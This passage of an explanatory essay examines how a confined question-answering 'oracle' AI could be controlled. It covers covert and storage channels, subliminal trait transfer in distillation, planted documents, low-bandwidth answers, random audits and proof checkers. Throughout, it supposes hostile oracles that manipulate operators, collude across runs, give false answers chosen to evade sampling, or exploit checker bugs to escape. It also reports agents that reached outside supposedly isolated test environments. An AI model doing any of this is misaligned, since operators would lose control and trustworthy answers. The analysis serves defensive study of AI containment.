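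Even where subjects are easier to separate, filtering out one subject weakens a model's knowledge of others, especially those closest to it. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained, document filtering raised the error on medical questions by 1.27, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The error on biology questions rose by 0.44, although the researchers wanted to preserve biology, and the error on general questions rose by only 0.03.

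Forecasting how people will behave is the extreme case, since it draws on the same knowledge as manipulating them. Suppose the water company wants to know how many households will use less water if it sends them a leaflet. Let P(save | m) be the probability that a household saves water after reading the message m. To forecast well, the oracle has to estimate this probability for whatever leaflet the company proposes, perhaps from records of earlier campaigns. But anyone who can estimate it for every message can also look for the most persuasive one:

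m* = argmax P(save | m)

The formula means the message m for which the probability is highest. Finding it takes more computation than a single forecast, but no more data. If the builders withhold the campaign records to make this search harder, the forecasts get worse too.

Builders can still withhold information about particular people. A forecast about 40,000 households doesn't require the names of the engineers who will read it, their e-mails or a plan of their building. Facts like these are precise and appear in few documents, so filtering has a fair chance of removing them. The company could also supply totals for each district instead of a record for each household. The oracle's data would then show what tends to persuade people, but not what would persuade the engineer on duty. This protection is useful, though a long question can reveal a good deal about whoever wrote it.

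### Errors and planted documents

Restricting an oracle to a fixed corpus also makes it rely on the corpus's errors. Suppose a clerk recorded in 1998 that a whole water main had been replaced, when the contractor had replaced only half. The oracle will treat the old half as new and may leave it off the list of likely leaks. Resetting the oracle doesn't help, because it will read the same record again. Engineers who repeat the question may mistake the repeated answer for confirmation. The corpus also doesn't show which of its records have gone out of date.

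Someone could also plant a false document in the corpus. Operators can detect changes made after loading if they compute a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string that changes if the files are altered, and recompute it before each run to check that it matches. This doesn't reveal a false document that was there from the start. Because a retrieval program fetches only a few passages for each question, one such document could make up much of what the model reads.

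O'Brien and colleagues added false documents to their own training data, hoping that incorrect biology would reduce their models' knowledge further. The documents did not substantially suppress the knowledge, and fine-tuning on them often increased it. This result gives little reason to think that false documents in a store would be harmless. In training, a false page is mixed with billions of other words, but a page from the store goes straight into the prompt, and the experiment with the abstracts showed how readily models use what they find there.

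A model that followed its documents more closely would repeat their mistakes more reliably. It could detect that 372 degrees is the wrong melting point for lead only if its weights contained facts about lead, and a strict designer may have tried to keep such facts out. The engineers are better placed to find the error. If they dig where the oracle indicated and find a sound pipe, they can look up which passages the program fetched, correct the record and run the same question again.

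## How can confinement leak?

Locking the corpus controls what an oracle reads, but its builders must also control what leaves the machine. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addressed this problem decades before the 2012 paper on oracles. It considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A water company might use such a program to work out its customers' bills and worry that it also sends their addresses to the program's author. Wrong bills would be evidence of a calculation error, but a leak usually leaves no trace. Lampson's *confinement problem* is how to run an arbitrary program so that it can pass information only to its caller.

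Butler Lampson identified three kinds of channel through which a confined program can leak data. *Storage channels* are files and other records that the confined program can write and an outside program can read. *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as its invoice, where the amount charged could encode a few bits of the customer's data. *Covert channels* are effects that nobody designed to carry information, such as the load that the program puts on a shared computer. Later usage is broader. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, also counts illicit uses of storage as covert.

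Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. He thought this impractical because a program depends on the operating system for almost everything it does, including things it never explicitly requests. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and whoever writes it has to find and block every channel. Lampson listed the kinds he could think of, but admitted that there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system.

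The same difficulty affects any audit of an oracle. Engineers who find and block twelve channels may still miss a thirteenth because their description of the machine left out the part it runs through. Testing the software for faults may not reveal it either, since a covert channel is typically a side effect of software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, adds that changing how a system allocates memory can remove or create a channel. A clean audit of one version may therefore not apply to the next.

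### How much can a leak carry?

A channel's *capacity* is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. A channel with a capacity of one bit a second can carry 86,400 bits a day, or about four pages of text. The Defense Department's guideline still accepts channels below one bit a second in most settings, because closing them can slow the computer for its legitimate users. It classes anything above 100 bits a second as "high", since many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Under the guideline, operators should be able, where possible, to audit the use of any channel that may exceed one bit every ten seconds.

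Noise reduces capacity but seldom removes it. Suppose a channel carries one symbol a second, each a 0 or a 1, and the receiver misreads a fraction e of them at random. Its capacity in bits per symbol is

C = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If the receiver misreads 45 per cent of the symbols, which is only slightly better than guessing, C is about 0.007. That still allows about 620 bits a day. Lampson made the same point without the formula, arguing that a program with any effect on a shared computer's performance, however slight, can send a message by using a suitable code.

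Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is a poor measure of danger, and propose using a "small message criterion" alongside it. At one bit a second, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in about two minutes. A language model with seven billion weights stored at 16 bits each contains 112 billion bits, which would take about 3,500 years to leak through the same channel. An operator can therefore rule out some leaks by limiting capacity, but a password or a yes-or-no answer is too short to stop this way.

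A leak also needs a receiver who can decode it. In Lampson's problem, the receiver is the program's owner, who knows how the program encodes the data. An oracle has no such receiver unless somebody has tampered with it or a related system is watching for the signal. Slow timing channels therefore matter most when the corpus contains secrets that someone wants to steal. If the worry is that the oracle will influence the world, its operators should probably focus more on the outputs that people and programs already read.

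### The machine's surroundings

A language model on a company server usually shares its processor, disks and operating system with other programs, and each shared part is a possible storage or timing channel. Moving the model to its own computer removes the channels that depend on sharing. For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, which lets the caller decide in advance what goes into each one. For example, a customer can agree on the invoice amount before the work starts, and a water company could have its oracle's answers printed at nine o'clock however long the computation took. The operating system must enforce the agreed values, sometimes by slowing the program down. Lampson noted that enforcement may be expensive and that customers who could tolerate some leakage might prefer to limit the channels' capacity.

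An operator can't mask the answer itself, because an operator who could decide the answer in advance would have no need to ask. Lampson's problem doesn't cover this channel. He wants to protect the caller from outsiders, so his confined program may tell its caller anything, but an oracle's caller may need protection from the oracle.

Information can also leak inwards. Gligor stresses that covert channels threaten a system's integrity as well as its secrets, and gives the example of an accounts program that prints cheques. An unauthorized person who can signal to the program may be able to decide who gets paid. If information leaked into an oracle, its operators could no longer list everything it had read.

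Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next. A reset achieves this inside the oracle, but records outside it may survive. Operators have good reason to log questions and answers in case they need to investigate a problem. If software later puts old conversations into the prompt, or somebody copies the log into next year's corpus, a sentence from one episode can reach another. The oracle could in effect leave itself notes, even though its corpus is read-only. A log doesn't create this path if only auditors read it.

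Software that acts on answers without review removes another part of the confinement. If a valve controller reads the oracle's list and shuts off the ten pipes on it, the oracle is operating machinery, even though its own computer is still connected only to a printer port. This can happen gradually and without any change to the oracle itself, so inspecting the oracle alone would not reveal it. Staff might start by typing each answer into the maintenance schedule, then write a script to do the typing, and eventually stop reading the answers because they have been right for a year.

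### Answers as training data

A training program for a different AI may also read the oracle's answers. In *distillation*, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect known as *subliminal learning*. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a teacher instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

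Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits pass in the same way. They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything that mentioned counting or spelling. After a student trained on what was left, its counting score rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student, trained on the unmodified model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6 per cent. When they limited training to the attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another, the student reached 59.8 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for its teacher.

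They also trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, replied in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. In a third experiment, the researchers steered a teacher into cheating at computer chess and trained students on its number sequences. These students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the unmodified model.

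In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. These contain much more information than the finished text. The difference was clearest when the researchers trained a teacher on an arbitrary mathematical function. A student trained on the probabilities learned part of the function, but one trained on the text alone learned only to reply in the right format. Publishing an oracle's answers without its probabilities would therefore probably reduce this kind of leak, though the letter-counting result shows that text alone can be enough to cause it.

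The effect also seems to need a student and teacher built from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers passed between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, in either direction. The largest rise in any preference was from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent, and most of the preferences fell. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA was responsible. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight more fine-tuning tasks, but these all used LoRA too, so they don't show whether the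 effect can occur without it.

Some defences look promising. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the transfer depends on a few rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removed the effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task.

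An oracle's owner could easily meet the conditions for this leak. If the water company trains its next oracle on the old one's answers about pipes, it will probably start from the same base model and may well use LoRA. Engineers who read every answer would find only information about pipes. But in these experiments the researchers chose the teachers' traits and did not test whether a model could use the effect to pass on a trait deliberately. The company can avoid the problem by not training on the answers or by starting from an unrelated model.

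### The people who run it

Security engineers usually have to assume that a system's operators are loyal. Gligor sets aside channels that only administrators could use, because administrators who wanted to leak secrets would have easier methods. That is sensible for a military computer, but an oracle can influence its operators more easily than anyone else. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong regards *social engineering*, manipulating people into breaking a system's security, as an oracle's fastest route to power. He doesn't think choosing operators of good character would solve this, since an oracle could offer an altruist a world without poverty or disease. It might also exploit rivalries within the organisation.

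Armstrong's evidence comes from a game devised by Yudkowsky, who played a confined AI while another person played its gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes the rules. The two players talk by text for two hours, and the AI wins if the gatekeeper types that the AI is out. The gatekeeper must keep talking, and must release the AI knowingly rather than by being tricked. The person playing the AI may not offer real bribes or make real threats. Yudkowsky won three of his five games, losing the last two after the sums at stake had risen.

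These games show that some people who expected to resist persuasion did not, but five games are too few to show how often that would happen. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, and they were volunteers interested in the subject. The players also agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. A gatekeeper stood to lose some money, whereas a real operator who released a dangerous system could lose far more. But a real oracle might have months instead of two hours, could use deception, and might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. Controlled experiments on AI persuasion are better evidence of how persuasive an oracle might be.

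Operators can also break confinement without being persuaded to. An engineer tired of carrying disks may connect the oracle to the office network for an afternoon, or a contractor may leave a wireless card in the machine. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from test environments that several developers had believed were isolated. Those agents had tools that an oracle would lack, so the incidents are weak evidence about what an oracle would do, but they are a good reason to distrust a developer's assurance that a machine is isolated.

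### What the halting problem rules out

Nobody can be sure of having found every channel, so builders might prefer to analyse the program and find out in advance whether it will do harm. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no general procedure can do this. The argument relies on the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure gives the right answer for every program and input. If one did, somebody could write a program that used the procedure to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.

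To apply this result to harm, suppose that a perfect checker exists. Harm(R, D) takes any program R and its data D, and returns "true" if running R on D will harm people and "false" if it won't. Now take any program T with input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm that has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Do something harmful.

The proof assumes that running T harms nobody, because T is only a computation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm gets to its second step only if T stops. Therefore

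Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone with the checker could solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The theorem applies to a checker that must be right about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Builders could instead use a checker that accepts only programs with a proof of safety. It would reject many harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one. Such a checker is useful in practice only if some useful programs can pass it, and the theorem doesn't establish whether any can.

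It is also possible to prove whether many individual programs halt, even though no method works for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the *busy beaver*, the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all programs of a given size in a very simple language. When they wrote, attempts to prove that about 40 programs of size five never stop had all failed. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the record holder since 1989, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, can't be beaten. The general busy beaver problem is still undecidable.

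An oracle's builders can make the proof easier by restricting the program. If they allow it only a fixed number of steps, as Bostrom suggests, they know that it will stop. They can also control a property of the output without analysing the program. *Rice's theorem*, which Alfonseca and colleagues also cite, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever print a letter of the alphabet. But an engineer who wants only digits can add a filter that discards everything else before it reaches the printer. The filter needs a few lines of code, and the engineer can prove that it works without knowing anything about the program.

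Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such proofs are possible for highly restricted programs. Engineers already use *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for superintelligence because a machine that could help with epidemics or poverty would need powerful sensors and would take the state of the world as its input. An oracle with a fixed data store has no sensors, and its input is a finite set of files and a question. Its builders have given up some usefulness so that they can prove more about the system.

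These proofs still cover only what has been described mathematically. An operating system can obey every rule about who may read which file and still leak information through timing, if the rules don't mention time. "Harm" is much harder to define than a rule about files, especially when it depends on what people do after reading an answer. The water company's engineers could prove that the printer will only ever receive ten pipe numbers and ten probabilities, but they would still have to dig to find out whether those pipes were leaking.

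## How much does limiting and checking the answers help?

Engineers who can prove that only digits reach the printer can go further and restrict the oracle to a list of answers they wrote themselves. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such a system a *low-bandwidth oracle*. In its most extreme form, people ask it one question and it can reply only "yes" or "no".

The model is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, seeks as much reward as it can get, and would earn more by escaping than by giving any answer. It also assumes that at least one possible output, e, would get the oracle released. An oracle that can print anything will therefore print e. A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list L = {l₁, …, lₘ}, and its builders have made sure that e is not on it. The oracle would still prefer to escape, but none of the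 permitted answers would let it. The design doesn't require the oracle to have good goals, as long as the list is safe.

If the list of allowed answers is short, people can consider each one. For answers that aren't limited to a list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permitting only shorter messages. Nobody knows how to measure K. It must also depend on the question, since "yes" is harmless in reply to "Is pipe 12 leaking?" but could be disastrous in reply to "Should we open the dam?"

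The list supplies part of the question, and the reward supplies the rest. Suppose L is a list of companies and the oracle should name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the company it names, |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is that company's rank at the end of the week. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0. On a list of ten, third place earns 7/9, or about 0.78.

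Armstrong and O'Rourke think this design could also handle questions whose answers are hard to score. To choose a research project, a funder could pay for the one the oracle recommends and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement could be entirely subjective, which greatly widens the range of questions the oracle could be asked. But this rewards the oracle for recommending projects that impress the funder, which aren't always the better ones.

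The reward also has to end with the episode. If the oracle maximized its total reward over many questions, it might give a series of answers that were each safe but together led to its release.

### Counting the possible replies

An oracle that picks one of N permitted replies conveys at most log₂ N bits. Some replies carry more information than they appear to.

| Permitted reply | Possible replies | Bits |
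|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 |
| A probability from 0.000 to 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Ten given pipes, in order of risk | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |

Putting ten pipes in order conveys more information than answering twenty yes-or-no questions. If the oracle also chooses which ten pipes to list out of 5,000, and gives each a probability to three figures, its reply carries about 220 bits, enough to encode a sentence of some forty letters. A yes-or-no oracle that sometimes fails to answer has three possible replies, because silence also conveys information. Response time is a covert channel that can add more, unless the operators fix it in advance.

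The number of replies also limits how far a hostile oracle can shift the odds of a disaster, X. For comparison, imagine that the operators receive a reply drawn at random from the list and trust it as much as they would trust the oracle. Each reply l comes up with probability 1/N. The most a hostile oracle can do is always give the reply that makes X most likely, so

P(X | oracle) ≤ N × P(X | random reply).

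A yes-or-no oracle can at most double the probability of disaster compared with random replies. If random replies would lead to disaster once in 10,000 times, a one-bit answer could raise that to once in 5,000, and a ten-bit answer could raise it to about 10 per cent. Each extra bit doubles the upper limit, so for twenty bits it is greater than one and no longer restricts the risk.

Limiting an oracle's answers is reassuring only if a random answer would be fairly safe. If the operators will open a dam whenever they read "yes", a random yes-or-no answer would flood the valley half the time, and an oracle could flood it every time with a single bit.

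### Can one bit do harm?

Armstrong and O'Rourke reasonably consider it highly unlikely that a "yes" or a "no" would get an oracle released, but an oracle could do harm without being released. In Yudkowsky's unfinished dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a character called Alice proposes asking an AI which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Her opponent, Bob, replies that an oracle with bad goals could choose the policy that favours some hostile future AI, even if the two machines never communicate. He is right that one bit would be enough to do this. But people wrote both policies, so the oracle can do no worse than pick the worse one. Operators who would accept a coin toss between two options risk little by letting an oracle choose, though they also have less to gain from its advice when both options are acceptable.

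The answer may also bring about the result that makes it correct. If an oracle names a stock and investors rush to buy it, the price rises because of the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone knowing the answer, or at least questions that are *top answer preserving*. They define this by adding a blank answer, ∅, to the list and requiring that

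argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where o′ ranges over the permitted answers. In words, the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent must also be the best one for it to give.

Suppose an oracle earns 1 if the stock it names does best and 0 otherwise. If it stays silent, a large company has a 60 per cent chance of doing best and a tiny company has a 5 per cent chance. If naming either one raises its chance by 5 points, the large company remains the best answer and the condition holds. But if the tiny company has so few shares on the market that a rush of buyers would give it a 90 per cent chance, the oracle does better by naming the tiny company, and its reward will make it look like an excellent forecaster. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions to ask are those like this one, where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. Operators can't test the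 condition directly, because they never see what would have happened if the oracle had stayed silent.

Some people argue online that even an oracle limited to yes-or-no answers could carry out any plan. It would answer honestly until people trusted it, then spell out its plan in binary. People can reconstruct a text of any length from answers to questions such as "Is the first bit a 1?"

For that to work, somebody has to ask for the bits and put them together. A one-megabyte program would take eight million yes-or-no questions. A user who asked them all would have removed the restriction himself, because the oracle could then give him the whole program. Ordinary questions about pipes don't give the oracle the same opportunity, because nobody who reads "yes, pipe 12 is leaking" would treat it as part of a program.

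A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Each answer can affect what the engineers do and which question they ask next, so twenty yes-or-no answers can lead them down any of about a million paths. An oracle that could predict their reactions might choose among those paths, but only if it had a goal that extended beyond the current question. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke insist on rewards that end with the episode. Operators can also write all their questions in advance, so that one answer can't influence the next question, and limit how many they ask. Without a limit on the number of questions, restricting each answer to one bit doesn't restrict the total information the oracle gives.

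### Two safe lists can make a dangerous message

Suppose the builders are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle chooses from 32 messages judged harmless on their own, but the operators read the two messages together, and nobody has checked the 1,024 possible pairs. In a water network, for example, closing either of two valves alone might be safe, while closing both would cut off the hospital.

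Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the two oracles could collude if the operators can't score the first answer until they have the second. Each would supply half of a message that leads to its release, and both would gain. If the operators can check the first half separately, they can score that oracle and shut it down before running the other, so the first oracle gains nothing from a message completed later.

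A search for a leak is easy to divide this way. If the network has 32 districts with 32 pipes each, the first oracle names a district, and engineers confirm with a flow meter that the district is losing water before the second oracle names a pipe. A fifty-year plan for the region's reservoirs is hard to divide because nobody can tell whether the first half is good without seeing the rest.

Running one oracle twice creates the same problem, even if the operators reset it in between. Both runs use the same program, so each can work out what the other would do and coordinate with it without communicating. A question can also restore part of what the reset erased, for example if an engineer types "You told us to close valve 3, so what should we do next?" Resetting therefore works best when rewards end after each answer, because the oracle then has no reason to coordinate with its other runs.

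### Random checks

People can also check the answers after the oracle gives them. Suppose an oracle answers a million questions a year, and engineers check 1,000 answers chosen at random and find no errors. If a fraction p of all the answers were wrong, the probability of finding no errors in the sample would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003, so the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

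That result is good if the oracle's errors are accidental, although it still allows for up to 3,000 wrong answers a year. It is very weak evidence about an oracle that deliberately chooses when to give a false answer. If only one of the million answers were false, a sample of 1,000 would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. The engineers would have to check 950,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

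A penalty for errors could deter such an oracle even if engineers don't catch every error, but the penalty would have to be large. If the oracle gains G from a false answer that goes unnoticed and loses F when an engineer finds one, checking one answer in a thousand deters it only if F is more than 999 times G. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, escape earns the maximum possible reward, and a penalty is unlikely to influence an oracle that has already escaped.

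Engineers are more likely to catch false answers if they choose which answers to check only after receiving them all, because the oracle then can't limit its errors to answers outside the sample. They should also check every answer that could do serious damage. If only 400 of the million answers concern valves that supply hospitals, checking all 400 takes less work than checking the random sample and leaves no false answer among them unchecked. These methods apply only to answers that the engineers can check.

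### Comparing several oracles

Operators who can't check an answer themselves might put the same question to several oracles. If two oracles are each wrong 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question in 10,000.

Their errors are unlikely to be independent. Two oracles that use the same repair records will both repeat a false entry, and language models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. If half of each oracle's errors come from shared sources and the rest are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.5 per cent of questions, fifty times as often as if all their errors were independent. So agreement between oracles is weaker evidence than it looks. Disagreement over a yes-or-no question is more informative, because at least one of the oracles must be wrong.

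Rewarding oracles for agreeing makes this worse. Each oracle would do best by giving the answer it predicted the others would give, and a common misconception can be easier to predict than an obscure truth. Oracles that all had the goal of being released might also settle on the same false answer without communicating.

*How to safely use an optimizer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a more limited use for comparison, which is to get a good-enough answer, rather than the best one, from an untrusted oracle. The method is provably safe if dangerous answers make up a very small share of the good-enough answers.

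How much a random restriction helps depends on the share of acceptable answers that are harmful. Suppose a million schedules for opening and closing valves would keep the town supplied, but ten of them would also do hidden damage. An oracle with bad goals would pick one of the ten. If the operators permit only a random one in every 1,000 schedules, about 1,000 remain, and the chance that any of the ten is among them is about 1 per cent.

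The oracle can respond by claiming that it found no permitted schedule. If the operators then relax the rule and permit one schedule in ten, the chance that at least one dangerous schedule is available rises to about 65 per cent. The post warns against relaxing the rule this way and suggests comparing results from different oracles. If a second oracle finds a permitted schedule under the strict rule, the operators know that the first one either failed to find one or concealed it. However, if a relaxed rule would serve both oracles' goals, both may report failure.

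### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics avoids many of these difficulties because a short program can check a proof that would take a genius to find. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob objects to a series of safeguards, including a sealed chamber on the Moon. Alice finally proposes that people choose a theorem in advance and that the AI try to prove it in *Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory*, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob admits that this system "might actually work".

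An oracle that must submit its proofs to a verifier is safer than an ordinary yes-or-no oracle because it can mislead people in only one direction. If the verifier works correctly, it outputs a 1 only when the AI has supplied a valid proof. It outputs a 0 if the theorem is unprovable, but also if the AI failed to find a proof or withheld one. An AI that could prove twenty theorems could therefore still send any of 1,048,576 patterns of 1s and 0s by choosing which proofs to submit, though every 1 would be true.

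Other researchers have also seen mathematics as the best place to start. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, argue that ordinary question-answering systems vary too much in design to be analysed rigorously as oracles. They prefer *computer algebra systems*, which solve equations and simplify formulas, and regard them as primitive oracles for mathematics. These programs can make mistakes, such as simplifying √(x²) to x, which is wrong when x is negative. Sarma and Hay want to connect them to theorem provers, which accept a result only if every step follows from the axioms. They worry that a more general AI could otherwise exploit faults in a mathematical component to give its user answers that are hard to verify.

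In 2017 the main obstacle was labour, because writing a proof that a computer could check was often harder than doing the most rigorous mathematics on paper. AI has largely removed that obstacle. Most of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the *kernel* checks each step of a proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that an unreleased model had spent about 88 hours on a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Formalising and verifying it took only another 17 hours.

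Two months later, Yudkowsky's own example, in which Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, became a real test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No human could have read it in that time, or perhaps ever, and Alpöge said that he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

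Dozens of people compiled the Lean code, and several independent checkers accepted the result. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

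### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question somebody meant to ask. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives an example. According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless programmer might write it in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

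People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of it. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that no pipe will exceed its safe pressure, but the definition of "pipe" covers only those installed after 1990. An honest oracle could give a valid proof even if the older pipes would burst.

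For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Checking the statement is harder in other cases. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. AI may also write the statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and then proves it. The separate checker verifies the proof but not the translation, so using this method in a confined oracle would let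 the untrusted system choose the question.

Readers of the 722 mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 could easily overestimate what a checker had confirmed. About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. Xena counts around 38 of the 290 results with code in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version.

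Checkers can also contain bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found in July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It allowed malicious code to make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any theorem can be proved. Later that month Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple sequence of numbers. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, he produced it with AI assistance and it exploited another fault in the kernel. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a formal report.

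A second checker, nanoda, did not have this fault, but according to a further note from Lean (2026), Kumar wrote a proof that could get past both checkers at once by exploiting a separate bug in nanoda. Using several checkers protects well against accidental errors, because two programs written separately are unlikely to fail on the same proof by chance. It protects much less against a capable AI that looks for a weakness in each one. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis, con-leche and con-ron, offer a better defence because each comes with a formal proof that, if set theory is consistent, it can't accept a false proof.

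Checking a proof can also give an oracle a way out of its box, because Lean files may contain programs that run while the computer compiles them. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of AI-written code for Fermat's last theorem, he first put them in a sandbox, since such code could in theory delete his files. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community's final checks on the Riemann hypothesis avoided this danger by using an inert export of the proof, which a checker can read without running any code from the original files. An oracle's builders would need to do the same, and also keep the proof inside the box, because 17 million lines can carry far more than one bit of information to anyone who reads them.

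Limiting the output this way also removes most of the design's value. Mathematicians want to read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for its ideas, but from a verifier that printed "1" and burned, they would learn only that a proof exists. Bob calls Alice's machine useless, at least for his own field, because he says researchers there spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove. If the AI suggested the theorems, it would again have a rich channel for influencing people.

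Bob's verdict is too harsh for engineering, where people often know what they want to prove. A railway company could ask the oracle to prove that a signalling program written by the company's own staff can never send two trains onto the same stretch of track. If the verifier prints 1, the company learns from that single bit that the program is safe in this respect, provided that its formal description of the track is right. If the verifier prints 0, the company doesn't know whether the program is faulty or the oracle is withholding a proof, but it can keep the old signals running while its engineers look for a fault.

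## What happens when a forecast changes what it forecasts?

A forecast that depositors will empty a bank next week can affect whether they do, because they may read it. An oracle's answer has no such effect on whether a theorem is true or a pipe is leaking today. Armstrong and O'Rourke's stock-picking oracle raised the problem of forecasts that affect their own outcomes for answers chosen from a list. When the oracle answers with a probability, we can calculate exactly how far the best-scoring answer differs from the honest one.

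### How a score rewards honesty

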